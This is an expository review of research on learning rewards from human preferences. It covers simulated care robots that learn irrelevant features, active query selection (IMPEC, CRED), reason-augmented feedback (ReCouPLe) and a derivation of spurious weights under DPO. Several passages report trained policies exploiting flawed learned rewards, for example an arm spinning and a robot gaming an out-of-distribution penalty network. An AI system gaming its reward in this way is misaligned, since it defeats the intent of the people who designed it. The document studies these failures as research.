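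In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people move the objects instead of the arm. The robot repeats exactly the same motion, so its speed and posture don't change and can't receive credit. In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to a cup that didn't matter. With traces made by moving the arm, none of the four models could tell which object to avoid. When the laptop was moved instead, one model learned to avoid roughly the right area, two avoided too wide an area, and the fourth failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested the method with users.

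## Simulated care robots that learned from irrelevant features

The robots in the previous section learned from a few pushes and a short list of features. A designer can instead give a neural network every available measurement and thousands of comparisons, and let it learn which measurements matter. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) is the first systematic study of how this goes wrong, using simulated robots whose true reward was known. The learned rewards predicted new preferences almost perfectly, but robots trained on them did badly.

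### Three tasks with a known reward

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward at each moment is

r = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the joint torques)².

The other two tasks come from *Assistive Gym* (2019), a physics simulator for care robots. In the feeding task, a robot arm carries a spoonful of food to a seated person's mouth. The reward rises as the spoon nears the mouth and when food goes in. It falls with effort, spilled food, force on the person and food that enters the mouth too fast. In the scratching task, the robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the skin near the itch, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact and presses no harder than a set limit.

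Tien and colleagues trained an expert robot on the true reward, then generated trajectories by making it act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. A simulated person compared every pair of trajectories and always picked the one with the higher true reward. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, or 52,326 pairs. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to train a neural network on these comparisons, then trained a new robot for a million steps to maximise the network's score.

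The network received all the relevant measurements, such as the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. It also received irrelevant ones, which the researchers call distractors, such as the angles of the robot's joints.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
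|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A robot can also fail because it practised too little to learn behaviour that scores well under its reward. The researchers ruled this out by scoring the failing robot and the successful one with both the learned reward and the true reward. In the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one 3.4, but under the true reward they scored −42.7 and −5.6. The ranking also reversed in the other two tasks. The failing robots had therefore practised enough, and the fault lay in the learned reward.

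### Why the reaching arm spun

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Its learned reward had put a small positive weight on joint speed, which is irrelevant to the true reward. In the preference data, fast joints and high rewards went together slightly more often than not. The learned reward also penalised one of the two torques and rewarded the other at almost every moment, although the true reward penalises both.

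A small spurious weight can do this much damage because nothing keeps the feature within the range it had in the preference data. Suppose the learned reward is the negative distance to the target plus 0.01 times the joint speed. If speeds in the preference data lie between 0 and 5, speed changes the score by at most 0.05. It can therefore reverse only comparisons in which the distances differ by less than 0.05, and almost all predictions stay correct. But a robot maximising the same score gains 1 by spinning at a speed of 100, and at most 0.4 from a perfect reach if the fingertip can never be more than 0.4 from the target.

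Optimisation thus pushes behaviour towards whatever the learned reward overrates, which is often something the preference data never covered. Validation accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the validation pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and contain no fast spinning either. Many of these pairs are also easy to rank, since an expert's trajectory differs from a random one in so many ways that even a flawed reward usually ranks them correctly.

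When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, the reaching robot improved a lot. Its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in.

### Why removing distractors did not help with feeding

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Most trajectories in the preference data approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward depended on the direction of that movement instead of the distance to the mouth.

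Let d be the position of the spoon minus the position of the mouth, in centimetres, along a line from front to back. The distance term of the true reward is −|d|, while the learned reward behaves roughly like d. When the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, d is −20 and both values are −20. They stay equal as the spoon approaches the mouth, where both are 0. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true value is −20 again, but the learned value is +20.

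The misleading correlation here involves a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so deleting the irrelevant features doesn't remove it. A designer can't delete the spoon's position either, because the reward depends on it. The data had too few comparisons in which the spoon had gone too far.

The scratching robot had a similar problem with direction. Its learned reward also favoured certain commands to the last two joints, so the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing distractors did not solve the task. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened. They suspect that the network relied on simple correlations that held throughout a trajectory, because a scratch depends on several measurements that matter only in combination.

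### Noise and hidden food

The simulated person so far never made a mistake. Tien and colleagues also tried four less reliable people, who

- chose by the logit model with β = 1,
- gave slightly less weight to earlier parts of a trajectory,
- skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or
- gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The robots did much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. For the first and third of these people, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Skipping pairs introduces no wrong labels, but it removes the comparisons that show which of two bad behaviours is worse.

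The researchers also compared the rewards directly using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best behaviour. On the feeding task's preference data, the reward learned from the β = 1 person was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour that emerged during practice (0.164 against 0.130).

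Hiding part of the state did more harm. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't infer that people care about the food from data that left it out.

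With the food visible, the learned reward produced a success rate of 97.3% in this test, compared with 60.3% in the table, probably because the reward network was larger. Larger networks steadily helped only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task, performance first rose with network size and then fell below its starting level.

### More data of the same kind

The number of comparisons mattered less than one might expect, as the success rates show:

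| Comparisons | Trajectories | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 120 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 324 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

The number of comparisons increased 67-fold but the number of trajectories only eightfold, and every trajectory came from the same expert with added randomness. More such data make a learner more certain about familiar behaviour and still include no examples of a spinning arm. However, for a simulated runner whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets.

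Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. One penalised the robot for straying from the preference data, using a second network trained to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. The robot found ways to exploit that network too, and did even worse. The other repair collected new comparisons while the robot practised. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers took 10 trajectories from the current robot, compared them with one another and with earlier ones, and updated the reward. Test error stayed very low, but the robot still behaved poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, so a better choice of comparisons might still work.

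### Choosing comparisons that separate two explanations

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied that question in six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops, so an agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with calm water. A learner may therefore conclude that people want calm water, and the agent can then earn its reward by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is the usual one 90% of the time during training but varies freely in the test.

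Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), starts from randomly chosen comparisons and then adds others in three steps:

1. It keeps a probability distribution over reward networks and draws ten networks from it. For each available trajectory, it estimates where each network would rank it among those already sorted, and selects the trajectory whose rank would tell the most about which network is right.
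2. It finds the trajectory's true rank by asking the person to compare it with a few others, as one would insert a card into a sorted hand. Equally good trajectories share a place.
3. It derives the remaining comparisons by transitivity. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a must be better than c.

A trajectory that goes straight to the goal ranks high whether the person wants the goal or calm water, so asking about it reveals little. A trajectory that stops in the wrong place ranks high under one explanation and low under the other, so asking about it helps distinguish them. The odd pairs in the snack example, where the peanuts did not come in the red packet, helped for the same reason.

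The chain also reduces the number of answers needed. The experiments limited it to 30 trajectories, which can be sorted by repeated halving with at most 119 answers, giving the order of all 435 pairs. But this method is sensitive to mistakes. One wrong answer at the start of an insertion can put a trajectory in the wrong half of the chain and reverse its order relative to about 15 others. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their experiments and name this as a limitation.

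IMPEC and the standard method received the same number of answers, 300 or 600 depending on the task. The table shows the average true reward over five runs.

| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Water, lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
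| Fetching a key, usually yellow | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Finding a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the higher average in every row, but the evidence is weak in most of them. The averages mainly reflect how many runs settled on the wrong goal. In a further test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 failed with the standard method (p = 0.082). Selecting informative pairs without building a chain also led to 6 failures.

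On one task, the standard method matched IMPEC's consistency when given 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times the data because IMPEC started from 150 pairs. But IMPEC also used 150 answers for sorting, so it reduced a person's effort by a factor of five.

### Changing the scene as well as the question

IMPEC can only compare trajectories that are already in the dataset. If none of them stops in the wrong place, no choice of questions will show whether people value reaching the goal or calm water. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by generating new trajectories in altered surroundings. It samples several candidate reward functions, plans the best trajectory for each and looks for the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It also searches for surroundings that make the comparison more informative. For example, if the short route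 always runs over asphalt, someone who picks it may like short routes or asphalt. Showing the same route over grass helps distinguish these preferences.

In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task. For a delivery robot, the median correlation between the learned and the intended reward was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for random trajectories in randomly varied surroundings. For a tabletop arm, the values were 0.97 and 0.75, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants what to prefer and gave the program a short list of features, so the study does not show whether the method would stop a neural network from basing its reward estimates on irrelevant measurements.

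Actively choosing comparisons has a poorer record with chatbots. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues used DPO to train language models of up to 7 billion parameters on newly generated answers. Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random pairs in how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses: in one fragile setting, scores on general ability tests fell by an average of 12 points with random selection but only 0.4 with active selection.

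Their method selects prompts with varied answers, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. A large gap can mean that the model is already confident about which answer is better, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs on which rival explanations disagree.

### What a known reward can establish about people

Because Tien and colleagues knew the reward that had produced the labels, they could check every behaviour against it and distinguish a bad learned reward from bad practice, which would be impossible with real people. They showed that a learner can end up with the wrong reward even after perfectly consistent answers to 52,326 questions. Real people give fewer and less consistent answers, so their honesty and effort won't by themselves prevent this error.

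The simulations don't show how often the error occurs in practice. The correlations came from how the researchers generated trajectories, and people teaching a robot might produce more varied ones. The "human preferences" in *Assistive Gym* are a list of penalties with weights that designers chose, and nobody who needs help eating supplied the labels. A real patient would also object as soon as the spoon went past their ear, while the simulated person could only respond to the program's queries.

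The treatment of mistakes is artificial too. With β = 1, the simulated person mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, because most pairs differed greatly in reward. Real people may make mistakes more often, and their mistakes may tend in the same direction.

### Later tests of accuracy and behaviour

Later experiments reproduced the failure and showed that a model's accuracy can reveal it if the test changes the irrelevant feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) used a simulated arm that should handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training. A standard reward model that learned from camera images correctly predicted 83% of new preferences for picking up a cube and 100% for pulling one. With the colours swapped, it correctly predicted only 17% and 5%. When models learned two tasks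 together from numerical measurements, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours only from 57% to 69%. The paper's remedy is to ask people for the reasons behind their preferences.

In another set of simulated tasks, the same researchers measured the reward models' accuracy on a task they had not been trained on. This accuracy correlated strongly (0.92) with the success of the robots trained with those models. Accuracy can therefore be informative if the test pairs break the correlations in the training data.

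Ordinary held-out accuracy sometimes predicts behaviour. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and behaviour across three simulated tasks. Their robots were refining what they had already learned from demonstrations, so they probably strayed less than robots that started from scratch. The reward models also ranged from untrained to fully trained, whereas Tien and colleagues compared models that were all fairly accurate. Success proves little about the reward, because, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, it also depends on how the robot explores and on the design of its controller.

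For language models, a reward model's accuracy is moderately correlated with the quality of the results it produces. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 when a reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.64 when a chatbot was trained on its scores. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different chatbots. A reward model's performance on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicts how well it picks from several answers, but results after training also depend on whether the chatbot and the reward model derive from the same base model.

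*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on answers from other sources may mislead, which is a reason to measure it on the chatbot's own answers. Wen and colleagues tried this, but it did not consistently improve the prediction. The chatbot produces these answers before training, and training then changes how it answers.

The problem also appears on real robots. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with the reward model of Lee and colleagues, the best competing model in their offline tests. That model often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with Lee's model, compared with 85% with Liang and Korkmaz's. On a two-stage task, it stayed at 20% with Lee's model, compared with 70% with Liang and Korkmaz's. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

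Liang and colleagues trained their model on failed trajectories as well as successful ones, because a robot often fails while it is still practising. Adding the failures raised the model's score for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

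## Asking people for the reason behind a preference

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information. Suppose someone watches a robot arm pick up a large red box in one clip and a small blue box in another, and prefers the first. They might want large boxes or red ones. IMPEC and CRED search for a comparison that separates the two explanations, but asking the person why may be easier. If the clips differ in eight features, naming the one that mattered adds at most three bits.

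*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added questions about features to the comparisons given to a car that learns people's preferences. In a lab study, this gave better results in the same number of rounds. Such questions require named features that people understand. ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, instead accepts a short reason in ordinary words, such as "avoids collisions".

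### Turning a reason into a direction

ReCouPLe computes a reward in three steps:

1. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list of numbers θ, and the reason into another list ψ of the same length.
2. A trainable network, the encoder, turns each moment of a trajectory into a list of that length. Combining these lists over time gives φ, which represents the whole trajectory.
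3. The reward is φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching entries.

The method then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Three losses shape the encoder. The reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to r∥ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. The consistency loss keeps r⊥ from explaining the choice. Its strict version penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories. Its lenient version only requires r∥ to differ by more than r⊥, and also fits the total reward to the choices. The third loss applies when r∥ makes up too large a share of the reward, which stops the encoder from moving everything into the direction of the reason.

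Let ψ = (2, 1) represent "the cube is larger" and θ = (1, 1) represent the task. The first two rows of the table show an encoder that has learned to detect only colour.

| Cube the arm handles | φ | φ∥ | φ⊥ | r∥ | r⊥ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red, colour encoder | (0, 5) | (2, 1) | (−2, 4) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Small blue, colour encoder | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Large, either colour, size encoder | (2, 6) | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
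| Small, either colour, size encoder | (0, 5) | (2, 1) | (−2, 4) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The colour encoder would have a low loss in ordinary training, because a gap of 2 predicts the person's choice with 88% probability. But r∥ is the same for both cubes, so it predicts the choice with only 50% probability, and the strict consistency loss adds a penalty of 2² = 4. With the size encoder, r∥ accounts for the whole gap of 3, so the penalty is zero. The remainder can still contain what both clips have in common, such as the arm picking something up.

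These formulas don't tie the words "the cube is larger" to size. If the larger cube were always red, the encoder could place redness in the direction of the reason and still satisfy the reason and consistency losses. The researchers therefore train on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, but the reason stays the same, so size is the simplest feature that fits them all.

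### Cubes with swapped colours

These are the cube tasks from the previous section, in which standard reward models failed once the colours were swapped. In training, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling, and blue for pushing and placing. A program always marked the clip with the larger cube as preferred and attached the reason "the cube is larger", so none of the reasons came from people.

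The table gives accuracy on new pairs with the colours swapped, averaged over three training runs. The "extra score" baseline also receives the reasons. It trains φ·ψ to agree with the choices but lets the reward itself use any feature.

| Input and number of training tasks | Tested on | One task, no reasons | All tasks, no reasons | Extra score | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
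| Measurements, two | Picking | 54% | 60% | 62% | 82% | 63% |
| Measurements, two | Placing | 83% | 82% | 80% | 94% | 81% |
| Measurements, four | Picking | 54% | 71% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Measurements, four | Pulling | 87% | 91% | 91% | 86% | 87% |
| Camera images, two | Picking | 17% | 17% | 29% | 71% | 43% |
| Camera images, four | Picking | 17% | 53% | 81% | 96% | 96% |

The paper reports up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy, which matches the 82% and 54% in the first row. The 54% comes from a model trained on one task without reasons. Compared with the best baseline trained on both tasks, the factor is 1.3. The gains from camera images are much larger. The lenient version adds little in the rows based on measurements.

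Most of the benefit comes from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy with swapped colours in the two-task setting fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% achieved by the model that ignored reasons. Rewarding the stated feature is not enough if colour can still help to explain the choice.

The strict version suits these tasks because one reason explains every choice. In another test, the program drew on four or five different reasons per task, and the irrelevant feature was background colour. Blue appeared with preferred clips in the task where the arm pushed a puck, and with rejected clips in the task where it pushed the puck around a wall. After the colours were swapped, the model without reasons was right 37% of the time on the first task and 23% on the second. The strict version reached 71% and 76%, and the lenient one 79% and 90%.

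Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. The strict version still predicted 78% of picking preferences after the colour swap.

### A task the model had not seen

To test transfer, the researchers trained on three puck tasks and tested on a fourth, which was to pick up a puck and place it with no wall in the way. The true reward in this test was a sum of known parts, such as grip and distance to the goal. The program chose the clip with the higher total and sampled a reason using the logit formula, so the reason it gave most often was the part on which that clip had the largest lead.

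On the new task, both baselines trained on all three tasks were right 55% of the time, compared with 66% for the strict version and 63% for the lenient one. With only 100 test pairs, chance alone typically moves each figure by about five points.

The paper also reports that its policies performed up to twice as well as the baselines' on new tasks, though it shows the success rates only in a graph. The robots learned from recorded trajectories that the reward model had scored, without practising freely. The result therefore doesn't show whether the reward would remain reliable under the kind of exploration that led Tien and colleagues' arm to spin.

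### Reasons that people make up

People can give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps.

Language models then sorted the explanations by content, and a manual check followed. In 21% of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the answer the person had rejected. One participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Another 34.5% of explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that these people remembered some of their actual reasons. A further 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

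The swap results show that a fluent, specific reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice. The explanations people gave after unnoticed swaps did not differ from ordinary ones in length or timing, so a developer couldn't use either to filter them out. The results don't show how often people's reasons are wrong when nobody has tampered with their choices.

In an older experiment that Wu recounts, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Even a false reason can be useful. Someone who says they chose a pair for the quality of its fabric probably does care about fabric, and a learner should pick up that preference rather than one for the right-hand side.

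A stated reason does harm when the chosen option is worse on the feature the person names. ReCouPLe's reason loss then teaches the model that less of that feature is better, and the strict consistency loss keeps the model from attributing the choice to any other feature. A missing reason is safer because the method falls back on ordinary Bradley–Terry training for that pair.

### Words that point the wrong way

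The fixed language model can also embed a reason poorly. Since r∥ equals (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/‖ψ‖², it is zero whenever the reason's embedding ψ is orthogonal to the task's embedding θ, whatever the encoder does. Opposite reasons also cause trouble if their embeddings are similar, as they may be for "the cube is larger" and "the cube is smaller".

ReCouPLe tested part of this by replacing its single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, including negations such as "smaller cube is not picked". Accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 82% to 87%. Every paraphrase was true and concerned size, so the test covers varied wording but not mistaken reasons.

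*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the instruction that accompanies a demonstration and list which measurements matter for it. The method then randomly changes each measurement left off the list and penalises the reward model if its score changes. Deleting those measurements would be riskier, because one mistake in the list could remove something essential. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the mistake.

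The language model can also complete a vague instruction. If a person says only "Stay away" and demonstrates a detour, the model compares the detour with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

### Treating silence as indifference

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what people leave out. They ask a person to compare two mushrooms, first overall and then feature by feature, and to say which features were important. The learner assumes every feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice, so it swaps the values of any combination of those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the original preference. Three unmentioned features that differ give seven extra comparisons, including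 some that break up correlations in the original data.

The assumption that a stated reason decides the choice, whatever the other features, fails when someone mentions only their main reason. Suppose a shopper gains 2 units of reward from peanuts, and 1.5 each from a low price and a large packet. They choose a cheap, large packet with peanuts over an expensive, small one without, and mention only the peanuts. One of the extra comparisons generated from that reason then wrongly ranks an expensive, small packet with peanuts, worth 2, above a cheap, large one without, worth 3.

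In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, this method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. Participants followed reward functions that the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly which features to name. People who described the important features did not report significantly more frustration than people who only made comparisons, and did not take significantly longer. People who answered the feature questions without giving a description were more frustrated and slower. This is odd, because the people who gave descriptions had to answer the same feature questions as well. With 12 people in each group, the difference may be due to which people were in each group.

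Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons for real judgements. For 350 comparisons of an off-road robot's simulated routes, human annotators picked a route and tagged it with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. Three annotators then compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them. With the learned reward at the higher of two weights, the approval rates were as follows:

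| Training of the reward model | Routes the annotators preferred |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 80% |

The reasons helped a great deal on their own, but a penalty that needs no extra work from people did at least as well, and adding reasons to the penalty did not raise approval further.

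### Letting the robot name the feature

A robot can avoid interpreting people's reasons by telling them in advance which feature to judge. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, since people tend to keep the features they attend to consistent. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, and the robot then asks for demonstrations that focus on the features that are still unclear.

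Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly when the robot named the feature (by 0.021 on a normalised scale). The reward got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or only showed its current motion (−0.016). The improvement depended on a weighting that identified which feature each demonstration was about. Without it, demonstrations from the explanation condition also made the reward worse (−0.017). When all three conditions used the weighting, their results no longer differed significantly. Explanations didn't reduce workload, and participants had no clear favourite among the conditions.

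*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), by the same team, applies the idea to comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its beliefs about poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the most informative comparisons, tells the person which feature to focus on and interprets the answer using only that feature.

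In a study with 12 people and ten comparisons per task, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced workload (p = 0.002 for both), but participants did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. The researchers told participants what to prefer and told the robot which feature it had learned poorly, so the study doesn't test what happens when that feature is misidentified.

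In simulations where the robot had learned only one feature poorly, explanations focused on that feature helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more questions. The answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others, and because the total size of the weights was limited, the other weights shrank as its weight grew. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but have not yet tested when to do so.

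## Hotel recommendations and training on ties

Asking people for reasons takes extra effort, and the reasons can be wrong. A learner can instead find out what doesn't matter from pairs of equally good options. Suppose two hotels have the same price, location and rating, but one has a larger lobby. If the training data favour neither hotel, the learner can infer that lobby size is irrelevant.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses such ties to reduce spurious weights in models trained on preference pairs with DPO. The paper first examines where those weights come from, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

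### A formula for the learned weights

Each answer has a list of features φ, and the model gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ). This is called a log-linear policy. To keep the notation short, θ here stands for the change in the weights relative to the original model. For each preference pair, Δφ is the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ(β·θ·Δφ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

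With β = 1 and starting weights of zero, this is the loss of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, so the results also apply to RLHF.

The solution depends on two averages over the training pairs. The vector μ is the mean of Δφ, so it records how much more of each feature the winners have. The second-moment matrix Σ is the mean of ΔφΔφᵀ. Its diagonal entries are the average squared differences in each feature, and its other entries are the average products of the differences in two features. The derivation takes four steps:

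1. The gradient of the loss for one pair is −β·(1 − σ(β·θ·Δφ))·Δφ.
2. When the score differences are small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, which turns the gradient into −(β/2)·Δφ + (β²/4)·(θ·Δφ)·Δφ.
3. Averaging over all pairs gives −(β/2)·μ + (β²/4)·Σθ.
4. At the optimum this average is zero, so Σθ = (2/β)·μ.

Moya and colleagues call the range in which step 2 is accurate the local regime. The error in σ is below 0.02 for score differences up to 1, and below 0.12 for differences up to 2.

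### Two routes to a spurious weight

Let the subscript c mark relevant features, which the paper calls causal, and s irrelevant ones, which it calls spurious. With one feature of each kind, average squared differences of 1 and an average product of ρ, the equation gives

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρ·μ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

The term with μ_s is the mean bias. If winning hotels have larger lobbies than losing ones, lobby size gets a positive weight, even if it is unrelated to price or location.

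The term with ρ is the leakage from relevant features. Suppose better hotels tend to have larger lobbies (ρ = 0.5 and μ_c = 0.4), but winners and losers have equally large lobbies on average (μ_s = 0). With β = 1, lobby size gets a weight of −0.53. The weight is negative because people who ignored lobbies would have ended up with larger ones more often. Since they didn't, the learner infers that they dislike large lobbies.

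Moya and colleagues prove that if there is any mean bias, or any correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, the spurious weight is "generically" not zero. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible values of μ and Σ. If someone picked those values at random, the two terms would almost never cancel exactly.

### When the two routes cancel

Choices do not pick μ and Σ at random, however, and the exceptions include an important case. The condition below is a derivation from the paper's equations, not a result that the paper states. Setting θ_s to zero in Σθ = (2/β)·μ shows that the spurious weight vanishes exactly when

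μ_s = Σ_sc · Σ_cc⁻¹ · μ_c.

Here Σ_cc is the block of Σ for the relevant features, and Σ_sc is the block that links irrelevant features to relevant ones. The right-hand side is the surplus of the irrelevant feature that winners would have just because the feature accompanies the relevant ones. The irrelevant feature gets a spurious weight only if its actual surplus differs from that amount.

Bradley–Terry choices that depend only on relevant features meet this condition in the local regime. Let D be the feature difference between options A and B before anyone chooses, and let w be the person's true weights. The person picks A with probability of about 1/2 + (w·D_c)/4. Averaging over which option wins gives μ_c = ½·Σ_cc·w and μ_s = ½·Σ_sc·w. Substituting this value of μ_c into the condition gives the same μ_s.

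In the shop with peanuts in red packets, for example, shoppers took the peanut snack 80% of the time, so the mean difference for peanuts was 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They took the red packet 74% of the time, so the mean difference for red was 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The peanut snack was the red one in 90% of pairs, so the average product of the two differences was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Peanuts therefore account for all of red's mean difference (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), and red gets no weight, just as in the earlier calculation once the learner recorded peanuts.

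The paper assumes that changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes people's preferences. If people also choose by the Bradley–Terry model and the learner measures every relevant feature, correlation by itself does not produce spurious weight. Spurious weight appears only if something else breaks these conditions, and the experiments do this in several ways.

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | What happens to the condition |
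|---|---|---|
| Linear, no choices | The program draws winner-minus-loser differences directly | Broken, because μ and Σ don't come from choices |
| Linear, relevant features only | Bradley–Terry choices based on relevant features | Holds |
| Linear, all features | Bradley–Terry choices based on both kinds of feature | Broken, because the "irrelevant" features affect the choices |
| Neural network | A hidden quality score | Broken, because the relevant features measure quality with noise |
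| Hotels | A utility score for each hotel | The irrelevant fields follow the utility score itself |

In the second experiment, the spurious weights overshot the predicted values and then drifted down, but were still above them after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation to hold. Training may also not have finished, because even without the approximation the best weights on the irrelevant features are zero, apart from sampling error.

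Another linear experiment is harder to explain. Its labels also depended only on relevant features, yet even after training on 50,000 pairs, accuracy fell to just below chance when the irrelevant features changed sign. A model that gave the irrelevant features no weight would have been unaffected, so in those data they probably carried information about the labels that the relevant features lacked.

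In the neural-network experiment, each relevant feature is the quality score plus noise of the same size. One irrelevant feature is six times the quality score plus very little noise, so it measures quality far more precisely than all ten relevant features combined. In the hotel data, a large lobby summarises what a model would otherwise have to infer from price, distance, rating and amenities.

Feedback on chatbots probably breaks the condition too. Annotators may respond to irrelevant features, and no model measures the quality of an answer perfectly. Spurious weights are therefore likely in practice, but biased choices or imperfect measurement cause them, and correlation only amplifies them.

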